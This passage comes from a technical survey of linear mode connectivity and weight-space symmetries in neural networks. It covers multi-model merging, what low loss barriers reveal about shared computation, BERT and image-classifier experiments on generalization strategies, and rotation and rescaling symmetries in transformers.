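Strong connectivity requires low loss only on the straight lines between pairs of networks, so it doesn't guarantee a convex basin, in which every weighted average of the networks has a low loss.

Adding a third weight to the two-weight network gives an output of w₁w₂w₃x and a loss of (w₁w₂w₃)². The settings (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3) all have zero loss. The loss is also zero along the line between any two of them, because at least one weight is zero everywhere on that line. But the average of all three settings is (1, 1, 1), which has a loss of 1. Anyone who plans to merge more than two networks should therefore test the merged network as well as the pairs.

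### Aligning two networks through a third

The pairwise version of the conjecture, which was all that Sharma and colleagues thought the existing evidence supported, is weak connectivity.

To test for strong connectivity, researchers trained three networks, A, B and C, independently, aligned A and B separately to C, and measured the barrier between the reordered A and the reordered B. If strong connectivity holds and the algorithm finds the right permutations, this barrier should be close to zero. They ran the test on VGG-16 and ResNet-20 networks of increasing width on CIFAR-10, using both weight and activation matching.

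The barrier fell as the networks got wider, but it stayed well above the barrier from aligning A and B directly. The permutations that connected A and B to C hadn't put A and B in the same basin. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the matching algorithms may be the cause, and they conjecture that strong connectivity is possible in sufficiently wide networks.

The direct and indirect routes produced dissimilar permutations, as measured by how often they paired the same units. The permutations didn't become more alike as width increased, even though the indirect route gave lower barriers in wider networks. As with the very wide networks that connect without any alignment, the low barriers here are weak evidence that units correspond.

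Ito and colleagues ran a similar test to compare matching methods. They aligned B and C separately to A, then measured the barrier between B and C. The barrier was lower with weight matching than with loss-based matching, and test accuracy varied less in the region around the three networks.

Their explanation is that weight matching aligns the strong singular directions of both B and C with those of A. B and C then partly agree, although nobody aligned them directly. The measured agreement score for B and C was clearly above zero. Loss-based matching searches only for a low loss between A and one other network, so the search does not favor solutions in which B and C agree.

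This indirect agreement is likely to be weaker than direct agreement. The agreement score behaves much like a cosine, and for VGG11 and ResNet20 it was at most about 0.2 even after direct alignment. If B and C shared only what each shares with A, their score would be about 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

### One permutation for many related networks

Some permutations found for one pair of networks also connect other pairs. Sharma and colleagues define simultaneous weak connectivity for sequences of networks, such as the checkpoints from a training run. It holds when a single permutation connects the networks at every matching step of two sequences. The permutation can still depend on the pair of sequences, so one that works for two training runs may not work for a third.

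Their evidence comes partly from the training checkpoints and pruned networks described earlier, where a permutation from the fully trained, unpruned pair also reduced the barriers between other versions of A and B. They also copied A partway through training and trained the copy to the end with the examples in a different order, then did the same with B. The permutation that aligned the original A and B also aligned the two copies if they were made after about epoch 5. From that point on, copies from the same run were linearly connected to each other without any permutation.

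Near-equivalence does pass from pair to pair in this case. The new branch of A connects to A, A connects to the reordered B, B connects to its own branch, and the two branches also connect to each other. But Sharma and colleagues used a looser definition of "connects" for these experiments, which allows error barriers of several percentage points. Each branch also shares its early training with the network it split from, unlike fully independent networks.

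### Searching for all the permutations together

The three-network tests used permutations that an algorithm chose for one pair of networks at a time. An alternative is to choose all the permutations jointly.

Crisostomi and colleagues do this with C²M³, short for cycle-consistent multi-model merging. The method gives each network p a permutation Pᵖ that relates its units to a shared ordering, which they call the universe. To match network q to network p, it goes through the universe:

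Pᵖ(P^q)ᵀ.

Going around a loop then always leads back to the start. For three networks, the full trip is

Pᴬ(Pᶜ)ᵀ · Pᶜ(Pᴮ)ᵀ · Pᴮ(Pᴬ)ᵀ,

and each transpose cancels the permutation next to it, leaving the identity. The cycle error is therefore exactly 0, compared with about 41 for Git Re-Basin.

C²M³ chooses the permutations to maximise the total similarity of the reordered weights over all pairs of networks and all layers. It uses the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which repeatedly replaces this problem with a simpler linear one, solves that with an assignment algorithm, and moves part of the way towards its solution. It updates all the layers together, so the result doesn't depend on a random layer order.

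Crisostomi and colleagues compared C²M³ with MergeMany, a procedure from Ainsworth and colleagues that repeatedly aligns one network to the average of the others. These are the test accuracies after merging five networks and applying the REPAIR correction. EMNIST is a set of handwritten letters.

| Networks | Dataset | MergeMany | C²M³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptrons | EMNIST | 86% | 87% |
| ResNets | EMNIST | 3% | 60% |
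| VGG16s | CIFAR-10 | 57% | 62% |
| ResNets | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 69% |

C²M³ did better in each case, but 69% accuracy is poor for a ResNet on CIFAR-10, where good networks exceed 90%. Without REPAIR, accuracy was 40%, so consistent pairings don't guarantee low barriers. Width again made a large difference, and the researchers report that the barrier disappeared when they merged three ResNet20s of 16 times the standard width.

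Merging a different subset of the same five networks also changed the accuracy, by up to about 20 percentage points. Surprisingly, for merging just two networks, permutations from matching all five worked better than permutations chosen for those two alone. The researchers suggest that having to fit the other networks can steer the search towards better solutions.

The best evidence for strong connectivity comes from Ito, Yamada and Kumagai's *Linear Mode Connectivity between Multiple Models modulo Permutation Symmetries* (2025). They confirmed that methods designed for two networks can fail to bring several into one basin. They then extended loss-based matching to search for all the permutations together. The merged network had nearly the same test loss as the originals, and the barriers between all pairs of reordered networks were small. The loss around the merged network also became flatter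 as they added more networks.

In the earlier three-network comparison, loss-based matching did badly when it aligned each network to A separately, but this result shows that a loss-based search that includes every network can succeed. Some failures of indirect alignment therefore come from the search rather than the networks. The result covers only particular collections of networks, whereas the strong version of the conjecture covers nearly everything that SGD finds. It also concerns only loss and doesn't establish which units correspond.

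### What it costs to restore transitivity

Several methods can produce equivalence classes of networks, or labels that stay consistent across a group of networks, but each has a drawback.

The simplest way to keep labels consistent is to align all the networks to one of them, so that every comparison goes through the same reference. But the result then depends on an arbitrary choice of reference. When Crisostomi and colleagues merged five ResNet20s of four times the standard width, using each in turn as the reference, accuracy varied widely and fell as low as 65%. Their method, C²M³, did about as well as merging with the best reference.

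Comparing each network to a reference also doesn't guarantee that the networks are close to each other. With a true distance, two networks within ε of the reference can be up to 2ε apart. With barriers, there is no limit on how large the barrier between the two can be. Which networks belong to the group depends on the choice of reference. In the example with outputs of 0.00, 0.04 and 0.08, the group includes all three networks if the middle one is the reference, but leaves out the last if the first is the reference.

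A joint method such as C²M³ makes the pairings cycle-consistent without favouring one network, but it must match some pairs less closely than separate pairing would. In the example with networks A, B and C, the best separate pairings have a total squared distance of 10 + 8 + 10 = 28. The best consistent set has a total of 44, and two sets tie at 44, so the choice between them is arbitrary.

One pair of networks that is hard to match can worsen the result for the whole group. When Crisostomi and colleagues merged three ImageNet ResNet50s, C²M³ with REPAIR reached only 7% accuracy, compared with 30% for MergeMany. They attribute this to cycle consistency, which makes matching the group as hard as matching its hardest pair. The joint search can also be slower: matching three ResNet20s of twice the standard width took 83 seconds instead of 4, although C²M³ was faster at 16 times the width. Because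 the search considers all pairs together, adding a network can change the neuron orderings of the others, so an interpreter may have to revise existing labels.

Another option is to measure every pair and cluster the networks so that each belongs to exactly one group and all pairs within a group are within tolerance. This requires many comparisons (4,950 for 100 networks), and it has to separate some networks that are within tolerance of each other. For example, networks with outputs 0.00, 0.04 and 0.08 can be grouped as {0.00, 0.04} and {0.08}, or as {0.00} and {0.04, 0.08}, and either grouping separates two networks that differ by only 0.04. Clustering also doesn't make the pairings of the networks' units consistent, so an interpreter may still need a reference or a joint alignment within each group.

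The last option is to take the transitive closure, which counts two networks as the same whenever a chain of near-equivalent pairs joins them. This always produces an equivalence relation and keeps every near-equivalent pair together, but the classes can become so broad that they mean very little. If the tolerance is 0.05, for example, a chain of 25 steps of 0.04 each puts a network that outputs 0.00 in the same class as one that outputs 1.00.

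The problem is worse for barriers if the chain can pass through any weight setting, including ones no training run produced. The chain can then follow any curved low-loss path in straight steps short enough to have almost no barrier. Researchers had found such paths between separately trained networks before anyone proposed the permutation conjecture.

Linear networks are an extreme case of this. In a two-layer linear network with invertible weight matrices W₁ and W₂, replacing the weights with gW₁ and W₂g⁻¹, for any invertible matrix g, leaves the output unchanged. Matrices with a positive determinant form one connected region and those with a negative determinant form another, with no path through invertible matrices between them. Swapping two hidden units multiplies the determinant of each weight matrix by −1, so it moves a solution from one region to the other. *Understanding Mode Connectivity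 via Parameter Space Symmetry* uses this to show that reordering hidden units connects all the zero-loss solutions in this family. They therefore all belong to one class under the transitive closure, and if two solutions are in the same class, we learn only that both have zero loss.

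## What a low barrier shows about how two networks compute

When two networks connect directly, without a chain of other networks linking them, the low barrier shows only that the networks on the line between them perform well. It doesn't show that the two compute in the same way, although one might expect averaging the weights of unrelated networks to produce nonsense. To find out why the averaged network performs well, researchers have looked at its hidden layers. They have found two ways in which it can work, and only one depends on the two original networks resembling each other.

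### Layers that average along with the weights

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity*, compared the averaged network with the two originals layer by layer. Let f_ℓ(θ) be the activations of layer ℓ in a network with weights θ, and let θ(λ) be the point at position λ on the line from A to B. Two networks have layerwise linear feature connectivity if, for every layer and every λ between 0 and 1, there is a positive number c such that

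c · f_ℓ(θ(λ)) = (1 − λ) f_ℓ(θ_A) + λ f_ℓ(θ_B).

In other words, blending the weights gives the same activations as blending the activations, apart from their overall size.

If this holds in the output layer, the averaged network makes the same predictions as you would get by averaging the two networks' logits. It is therefore right whenever both networks are right, so its error rate is at most the sum of theirs. If each network has 5% error, the averaged network could still have 10% error, so the property guarantees a low barrier only when both networks are accurate.

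Zhou and colleagues tested two kinds of connected pairs. Some were copies of one network that trained separately after a shared start. The others were perceptrons and ResNet-20s, the latter 32 times the standard width, that the researchers had trained independently and then aligned. For each test image, they compared the averaged network's activations with the average of the two networks' activations. The cosine similarity was close to 1 in nearly every layer, and the scaling factor c was usually close to 1 as well. Pairs that weren't connected scored much lower.

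The activations of A and B were clearly less similar to each other. The researchers report this to rule out the trivial explanation that the two networks' layers were already identical. But it also limits what we can conclude, because the property describes how the averaged network relates to A and B, and it can hold even when A and B differ considerably.

### Two conditions that make the layers average

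Zhou and colleagues proved that the property follows from two conditions, with c equal to 1. They call the first weak additivity. It requires the ReLU to act like a linear function on the two networks' inputs to it, a and b:

σ((1 − λ)a + λb) = (1 − λ)σ(a) + λσ(b).

For a single unit, this holds when a and b have the same sign. With a = 4 and b = 2, both sides equal 3 at the midpoint. With a = 4 and b = −2, the left side is 1 and the right side is 2.

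The second condition, commutativity, concerns the activations z of one layer and the weights W of the next:

W_A z_A + W_B z_B = W_A z_B + W_B z_A.

Exchanging the two networks' activations must leave the total unchanged. To see how the conditions work together, take the midpoint and suppose that one layer already averages correctly. Ignoring biases, which average without any trouble, the next layer computes

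¼(W_A z_A + W_A z_B + W_B z_A + W_B z_B)

before the ReLU. By commutativity, the two mixed terms add up to the same total as the other two, so this equals ½(W_A z_A + W_B z_B). Weak additivity then carries the average through the ReLU. Both networks receive the same input, so the argument starts at the first layer and works upwards.

We can also write commutativity as (W_A − W_B)(z_A − z_B) = 0. Weight matching makes the difference in weights small and activation matching makes the difference in activations small, which would explain why both methods produce connected networks. In the measurements, the product was close to zero although neither difference was, which means the next layer's weights differed mainly in directions where the activations didn't.

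The best evidence here for shared computation comes from model stitching, which runs an input through the lower layers of network A and then the upper layers of network B. Researchers usually train an extra layer to translate between them, but Zhou and colleagues left it out.

| Network | Error of the two originals | Error after stitching, depending on the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, MNIST | 1.9% and 1.8% | 1.9% to 2.7% |
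| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 6.9% and 7.1% | 6.9% to 11.8% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 8.7% and 8.6% | 9.0% to 13.4% |

B's upper layers mostly work when given A's activations, which is more informative than a low barrier because stitching involves no averaging. At some layers, though, stitching adds almost 5 percentage points of error. The researchers also stitched only networks with a shared start. The VGG-16s and ResNet-20s shared their first five epochs, and the perceptrons shared their starting weights, so we can't tell from these results whether aligned networks from different seeds would do as well.

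Layerwise linear feature connectivity also depends on the inputs. The earlier pair of two-unit networks on which activation and weight matching disagree shows this when their units are paired in order. On inputs of the form (t, t), the hidden activations are t and 2t in A, in B and in the averaged network, so the property holds exactly. It fails on the input (1, −1), where the hidden activations are (1, 0) in A and (0, 2) in B, which average to (0.5, 1), but are (0, 0) in the averaged network.

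### Wide networks that connect without alignment

The very wide networks in *Do We Really Need Permutations?* are linearly connected when their units stay in the original order. This table gives the midpoint barriers for the widest networks, averaged over three merges, next to the barriers after weight matching. The perceptrons and VGG-11s were 16 times the standard width, and the ResNet-20s were 32 times the standard width.

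| Network and dataset | Accuracy barrier, no alignment | Accuracy barrier, aligned | Loss barrier, no alignment | Loss barrier, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, MNIST | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.013 | −0.003 |
| Perceptron, Fashion-MNIST | 2.5% | 4.9% | 0.056 | 0.155 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 1.3% | 7.0% | 0.066 | 0.177 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 2.7% | 5.1% | 0.087 | 0.173 |

The researchers calculated the loss barriers after temperature scaling. They fitted the temperature on 20% of the test images and measured the loss on the rest. Without this correction, the averaged networks' loss stayed well above that of the originals, even where accuracy had recovered.

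For ResNet-20, the standard deviations are 1.5 points without alignment and 2.9 points with it. These are too large to rank the two methods from three merges, so the table doesn't show that alignment does harm. Two of the four unaligned pairs have barriers that exceed Frankle and colleagues' 2% cut-off, but an accuracy loss of 1 to 3 points is still remarkably small for unaligned networks.

The researchers also shuffled the units of both networks at random before averaging the networks. In the widest networks, accuracy stayed high, and the loss barrier was nearly the same as with the permutation from weight matching. Two networks can therefore connect under many pairings of their units, and a low barrier doesn't show which pairing, if any, is right.

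### Two computations side by side

To explain this result, *Do We Really Need Permutations?* introduces layerwise exponentially weighted connectivity. It holds when

f_ℓ(θ(λ)) = (1 − λ)^ℓ f_ℓ(θ_A) + λ^ℓ f_ℓ(θ_B)

in every layer. The averaged network's activations are still a mixture of A's and B's, but they shrink with every layer. At the midpoint of a network with four layers of weights, the output is (1/2)⁴ = 1/16 of the sum of the two networks' outputs, or an eighth of their average. Apart from this shrinkage, which temperature scaling corrects, the averaged network behaves like an ensemble, in which one runs both networks and averages their logits.

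Away from the midpoint, the nearer network dominates. A quarter of the way from A to B in a four-layer network, A is weighted by 0.75⁴ and B by 0.25⁴, so A contributes about 99% of the mixture.

This pattern follows from weak additivity and reciprocal orthogonality, the absence of interference that the matching method from November 2026 aims for:

W_A z_B = 0 and W_B z_A = 0.

The averaged layer again produces four terms, but now the two mixed terms vanish. Each remaining term is multiplied by another factor of 1 − λ or λ, which causes the exponential shrinking. The proof assumes no biases.

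Here is a small example. Two networks have two inputs, two hidden layers of two ReLU units each, and one output. All weights are zero except these:

- In A, unit 1 of the first layer receives the first input, unit 1 of the second layer receives its activation, and the output receives the activation of that second unit. Each of these weights is 1.
- B has the same chain, but it starts from the second input and uses unit 2 in both layers.

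For positive inputs, A outputs x₁ and B outputs x₂. The averaged network contains both chains and outputs (x₁ + x₂)/8. Suppose every input has the form (t, t) and the right answer is t, so both networks are perfect. The averaged network outputs t/4, and multiplying its output by 4 makes it perfect too. A similar correction works at every other point on the line. The two networks therefore connect after rescaling, even though they have no working unit in common and use different inputs, so that on (1, 0) A outputs 1 and B outputs 0.

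Trained networks come close to this arrangement when they are wide and their weight tables have low rank, meaning that a layer's output varies in few independent directions compared with its width. Most units in such layers stayed near zero. If 5% of the units in each network are active, by chance only about 5% of A's active units share a position with an active unit of B, so the two networks can use mostly separate parts of the same layer. Low rank also means that A's next layer responds to few directions, so B's activations have little effect on it. Consistent with this account, the measured size of W_A z_B relative to W_A z_A fell in every layer after the first as width increased.

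Two networks can score well on weak additivity without having learned anything in common. Even for two random vectors with many entries, the ReLU of their sum and the sum of their ReLUs have a cosine similarity of about 0.93.

The researchers considered whether wide networks simply tolerate large changes to their weights. When they moved a trained network's weights in a random direction by the distance between two trained networks, its accuracy barely fell. Its hidden activations also barely changed, because the change was spread thinly over many weights. But the activations of two independently trained networks showed a different pattern of similarity. Tolerance to random changes also wouldn't explain why the averaged network needs a temperature correction.

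The result requires strong weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights during training. The main experiments used a coefficient of 0.003. With 0.0001, large barriers remained for the unaligned VGG-11s and ResNet-20s, and both conditions failed. Zhou and colleagues used 0.0001 or 0.0005 for their CIFAR-10 ResNets. Training with Sophia, an optimizer that uses curvature information, also left clear barriers in every case except MNIST. All the experiments used small images. Connection without alignment is therefore not a general property of trained networks, and where two networks connect only after alignment, the pairing of units must contribute to the connection.

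### Telling the two explanations apart

Commutativity and reciprocal orthogonality can't both hold in a working layer. Reciprocal orthogonality makes the mixed terms zero, so commutativity would require W_A z_A + W_B z_B to be zero too, which means the two networks' signals would have to cancel. Aligned networks connect because they are similar in the ways that affect the next layer, while the very wide unaligned networks connect because they are different enough not to interfere with each other. Applying weight matching to the wide networks made the active units of A and B overlap much more, as expected.

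The similarity measurement can't distinguish these cases at the midpoint, because the exponentially weighted mixture there is the plain average divided by 2^(ℓ−1), and cosine similarity ignores size. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* therefore tests commutativity directly. Without alignment, commutativity failed in every layer except the first, where both networks receive the same input.

The overall size of the activations is also informative in perceptrons, where it shrank exponentially with depth, as predicted. It didn't in VGG-11 and ResNet-20, probably because BatchNorm rescales the activations. Points away from the midpoint are informative in any network. A quarter of the way from A to B, a plain average weights the two networks 3 to 1 in every layer, while the exponential version weights them 27 to 1 by the third layer.

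### Text classifiers that barriers separate

Some researchers have instead asked whether a barrier reveals a difference in how networks work. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied 100 copies of BERT, a pretrained language model, that were fine-tuned (trained further) to judge whether one sentence implies another. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights, and their fine-tuning differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer.

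The researchers used the convexity gap, which is the highest barrier between any two points on the line, instead of the ordinary barrier between its ends. This catches bumps that the ordinary barrier misses. If the loss along the line goes 0.5, 0.2, 0.5, 0.2, 0.5, the barrier between the ends is zero, but the barrier between the two dips is 0.3. A clustering algorithm then used these gaps to divide the networks into a group of 88 and a group of 12.

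The groups did almost equally well on ordinary test sentences, but not on sentences designed to catch a shortcut. "The pilot thanked the teacher" doesn't imply "The teacher thanked the pilot", but a network that only checks whether the same words appear will predict that it does. Juneja and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 networks that detect duplicate questions and 48 that classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. The scores in the last four rows of this table are F1 for duplicates and a correlation for grammar, and 1 is perfect for both.

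| Task and test set | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Implication, ordinary sentences | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Implication, misleading word overlap | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| Duplicate questions, ordinary | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| Duplicate questions, scrambled words | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| Grammar, familiar sources | 0.601 | 0.600 |
| Grammar, new sources | 0.537 | 0.576 |

The implication result is the most convincing. The smaller group relied more on shared words, while the larger group seemed to use sentence structure, including some shortcuts based on it. But even the larger group was usually wrong on the misleading pairs, where random guessing would get 50%. The other two tasks provide weaker evidence because the gap on scrambled questions is small and the smaller grammar group contains just one network.

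The barriers probably don't come from the order of the units. The researchers ran Ainsworth and colleagues' alignment method within each attention head, and it left every unit where it was. They acknowledge that the method may have missed a better permutation.

Barriers also track strategies less closely than the table suggests. On the implication and duplicate-question tasks, the two groups differed in ordinary accuracy as well, so the barriers may partly reflect general quality. The distance between two networks' weights also predicted their behaviour well. RoBERTa, a similar model with longer pretraining, had barriers of about the same size but no clear groups, so a barrier between two networks doesn't always mark a split in strategy.

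Juneja and colleagues also connected networks from the two groups by a curved path. The ordinary loss stayed nearly constant along it, but the loss on the misleading sentences rose and fell. A path can therefore be nearly flat on one test set while the networks on it change how they handle another.

A formula for the height of the barrier helps to explain why it is such an indirect sign of strategy. Singh, Adilova and colleagues (2024), in *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity*, approximate the barrier at position λ as

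(λ(1 − λ)/2) · Δᵀ(λH_A + (1 − λ)H_B)Δ,

where Δ is the difference between the two networks' weights, and H_A and H_B describe how sharply the loss curves around each network. With a single weight and equal curvature k at both ends, the midpoint barrier is kΔ²/8. Doubling the curvature doubles the barrier, whether or not the networks work in the same way. The approximation was reasonably accurate for networks that shared part of their training. For the aligned wide networks that Ito and colleagues tested, a similar prediction was far too high.

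### Image classifiers that rely on a planted cue

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022), Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues controlled what their networks relied on. They added a small box to CIFAR-10 photographs, in a position that depended on the class. A network could then classify a photograph by the object in it or by the position of the box. They call two networks mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave their loss unaffected. Moving the box, for example, affects the loss only of a network that uses the box's position.

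They trained some ResNet-18s on images with boxes and others on images without them. Curved paths of low loss connected the two kinds of network, but no straight path did, even after activation matching. From this and similar results, they conjecture that two networks are mechanistically dissimilar if no symmetry of the architecture makes them linearly connected.

Lubana and colleagues say explicitly that this doesn't imply the reverse, that connected networks are similar. They point out that any two solutions of a linear system y = Wx are connected, whichever inputs each solution uses. The networks above that output x₁ and x₂ are another example if we allow the rescaling.

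The conjecture needs to be limited to networks that training finds. Ainsworth and colleagues built two networks by hand that compute the same function on every input in a square region, and so respond identically to any change within it, yet no reordering of their units makes them linearly connected.

The researchers then took networks that had learned to use the box and fine-tuned them on photographs without one. With a small or medium learning rate, a fine-tuned network usually stayed connected to the original and still relied on the box. With a large learning rate, it stopped relying on the box, and a barrier appeared between it and the original. But when every original training image had an informative box, a barrier appeared even with a small learning rate, because the network had learned nothing about the objects and fine-tuning had to change how it worked.

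In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned on just 2,500 photographs without boxes. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with a method that deliberately creates a barrier between the old and new networks, and also encourages similar activations with and without the box. These are the accuracies when 60% of the original training images had an informative box:

| Test images | Ordinary fine-tuning, small learning rate | Fine-tuning that creates a barrier |
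|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.8% | 74.1% |
| Box in the right position | 98.7% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random position | 17.5% | 73.4% |
| Box kept, photograph replaced at random | 90.1% | 8.8% |

On images without a box, the two networks differ by 1.7 percentage points, so they would count as the same under a tolerance of 2 points. But the first network's predictions almost always follow the box, while the box has little effect on the second's.

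Creating a barrier doesn't determine what the new network will rely on. On another dataset, the researchers joined each photograph to a picture of clothing that indicated the photograph's class. When they left out the part of the method that encourages similar activations, one set of networks reached 71% accuracy without the clothing cue and 20% with it, so these networks still used the cue, but it now led them to the wrong answer.

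### What a barrier test needs beside it

A researcher who wants to show that two networks share a mechanism should first measure the barrier for random pairings of the two networks' units, with the same corrections, as a control. If random pairings do about as well as the chosen one, the low barrier is no evidence that the paired units correspond. It also helps to report the fitted temperature. For a perceptron with four layers of weights, a value near 1/8 at the midpoint would suggest that two computations are running side by side.

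The next step is to apply A's weights to B's activations in each layer and compare the result with what A normally computes. A result near zero means that A's weights barely respond to B's activations, while a close match means that B's activations can replace A's as input to that layer. Stitching extends this test through A's remaining layers to its output. The test matters most for aligned networks trained from different seeds, since they haven't shared any training.

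The researcher also needs inputs on which plausible strategies give different answers, such as photographs with the box moved or sentences with the same words in a different order. Both original networks have to respond to these inputs in the same way, so testing only the averaged network isn't enough. Lubana and colleagues' stricter standard, which they call mechanistic connectivity, requires the path between two networks to have no barrier on any of the altered test sets. Their definition covers only the changes someone thought to include, and in practice each test set needs its own tolerance.

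Two networks that respond identically to every altered input may still compute those responses through different internal steps. To support a claim about particular units, a researcher has to intervene on those units. One way is to replace a unit's activation in A with that of its matched unit in B, after correcting for scale, and check whether A's later layers and output stay the same.

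## Wider families of transformations and approximate symmetries

More networks count as the same if we loosen the tolerance or allow other transformations as well as reordering neurons before comparing them. Transformers have exact symmetries that perceptrons lack, and alignment methods that use these symmetries have connected networks that permutations alone could not. But a description that applies to a whole class of networks must stay true under every transformation allowed within that class, so allowing more transformations leaves an interpreter with fewer descriptions to use.

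### When permutations are not enough

The two-weight network from earlier outputs w₂w₁x. If the correct output is x, every setting with w₁w₂ = 1 is perfect, including (1, 1) and (100, 0.01). Halfway between these two, the weights are (50.5, 0.505). Their product is about 25.5, so the squared error on the input 1 is about 600. Reordering can't remove this barrier, but rescaling can, because it turns one network into the other.

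*Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* proves that such barriers can be arbitrarily high in many networks that allow rescaling between their last two layers, even after the best reordering of the units between those layers. If the weights are bounded, so is the barrier. The paper suggests that SGD reaches only a small part of the set of solutions, which may be why very high barriers rarely appear in experiments.

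The same paper counts 2^(l−1) separate regions of zero-loss solutions in a linear network with l layers and square, invertible weight matrices, whatever the width. With three layers of width one, the condition is w₁w₂w₃ = 1, so either none or exactly two of the weights are negative, which gives four regions. A path between regions would have to take a weight through zero, where the product can't be 1. Adding a skip connection changes the condition to w₃(w₂w₁ + 1) = 1 and reduces the number of regions to three, so which solutions a zero-loss path can join depends on the architecture.

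### Where each transformation is exact in a transformer

A transformer represents each piece of its input, such as a word or a patch of an image, as a vector. Each layer uses these vectors to compute results that are added back to them, and the running total is called the residual stream. Feed-forward layers process each vector separately. Each attention head compares a "query" vector from one position with "key" vectors from others, uses the resulting scores to mix "value" vectors, and multiplies the mixture by an output matrix before adding it to the stream.

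| Part of the transformer | Transformations that leave the function unchanged |
|---|---|
| Hidden units of a feed-forward layer | Reordering |
| Attention heads in a layer | Reordering |
| Ungated branch of a gated feed-forward layer | Rescaling each unit |
| Residual stream | Rotation or reflection, and one overall rescaling |
| Queries and keys, or values and outputs, inside a head | Any invertible map, unless the position encoding restricts it |

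Hidden feed-forward units allow so few transformations because the nonlinear function acts on each unit separately. For example, a ReLU turns the activations (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate them by 90° to (1, 1), then apply the ReLU and rotate back, we get (1, −1) rather than (1, 0). *GaugeQuant* (2026), which uses symmetries to compress language models, likewise finds that the weights can't fully absorb a rotation of this layer.

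Many current models use gated feed-forward layers, which multiply two branches together and apply the nonlinear function to only one of them. Tripling a unit's weights in the linear branch and dividing its outgoing weights by three leaves the layer's output unchanged.

The residual stream can be rotated because it passes through normalization instead of a unit-by-unit function. RMSNorm, a common form of normalization, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. It turns (3, 4) into (0.85, 1.13). Rotating (3, 4) by 90° gives (−4, 3), which RMSNorm turns into (−1.13, 0.85), the first result rotated by 90°. The network therefore computes the same function if every matrix that writes to the stream applies the rotation and every matrix that reads from it undoes the rotation. RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, which has to be moved into the next layer's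 weights before the rotation is applied. LayerNorm needs a further rewriting step.

An attention head's scores depend on its query and key matrices only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. Replacing W_Q with W_Q M and W_K with W_K M⁻ᵀ, for any invertible matrix M, leaves this product unchanged. The product of the value and output matrices has the same kind of symmetry. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) used rotations of this kind to improve model merging.

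Most recent language models restrict M by using rotary position encoding, which rotates pairs of coordinates in the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. M must then commute with these rotations, so it can only rotate and rescale within each pair. Tran, Bui and colleagues (*Functional Equivalence in Attention*, 2026) proved that, outside exceptional weight settings, the only other symmetries of an attention layer with rotary encoding are reordering its heads and applying invertible maps to values and outputs.

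*Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) counts H × D² free numbers in the queries and keys of a basic layer with H heads of size D. Rotary encoding and sharing keys within each of G groups of heads reduce the count to G × D. For 32 heads of size 128 in eight groups, it falls from 524,288 to 1,024.

### Barriers for vision transformers and GPT-2

*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* tested how much the wider families help. The researchers trained small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 from four seeds, and two small GPT-2 language models on a collection of books. To align two networks, they looked for one rotation of the residual stream, an ordering of the hidden units in each feed-forward layer, and an ordering of the heads in each attention layer. They compared heads by their query–key and value–output products, which stay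 the same under any invertible map inside a head.

Their version of weight matching solves exactly for the rotation that brings the two networks' residual-stream weights closest together, and pairs heads and units as described earlier. Their loss-based matching starts from that result and adjusts both the rotation and the orderings to lower the loss of blends in which each network contributes between 40% and 60%. For comparison, they ran loss-based matching allowing only reorderings, not rotations, of the residual stream.

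| Alignment | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching, with rotation | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Loss-based, reordering only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Loss-based, with rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

These were the first zero barriers between independently trained vision transformers. The GPT-2 barrier is much lower than before but isn't close to zero. A 0.41 rise in loss means the blended model typically gives the correct next token about two-thirds of the probability it would otherwise have.

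Permutations fell short because nothing in the residual stream ties information to single coordinates. Two seeds can store the same information along directions that differ by a rotation, and reordering coordinates cannot undo a general rotation. The weight-matching results fit this explanation. The barrier fell steadily and levelled off after five rounds when the stream could be rotated, but further rounds brought no significant improvement when it could only be reordered.

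Loss-based matching barely changed the orderings of heads and hidden units that weight matching had found. Most of the improvement came from a small correction to the rotation. The zero barrier therefore adds little evidence about which hidden units correspond, because the pairing still comes from comparing weights.

A rotation in 256 dimensions has 32,640 adjustable angles, but one comparison suggests that fitting them to the training data would not connect just any two networks. When the fitting started from weight matching, the barrier reached zero within one or two passes through the data, whereas without that start a barrier remained after 15 passes.

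The researchers also tried the blended pairings of units that Sinkhorn's algorithm produces. These often improved the averaged network, but the transformed B no longer computed exactly the same function as the original. A low barrier found this way is therefore between A and an approximation of B, and the error of that approximation would need a separate tolerance.

### Larger pretrained models

*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) extends loss-based matching to much larger networks. Li and Shen added the invertible maps inside attention heads and an overall rescaling of the residual stream to the set of transformations, and they transformed both networks instead of only one.

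| Alignment | Vision transformer (Base), ImageNet | Pythia, 160 million weights | Pythia, 1 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.57 | 6.28 | 4.60 |
| Weight matching, with rotation | 6.50 | 6.04 | 4.75 |
| Earlier loss-based method | 2.00 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Li and Shen's method | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

Weight matching barely helped here, even with rotations, so a wider family of transformations is of little use without a good way to search it. Transforming both networks also lowered the vision barrier from 1.05 to 0.82. Li and Shen prove that this allows no alignments that can't be reached by transforming just one network, so the gain came entirely from an easier search.

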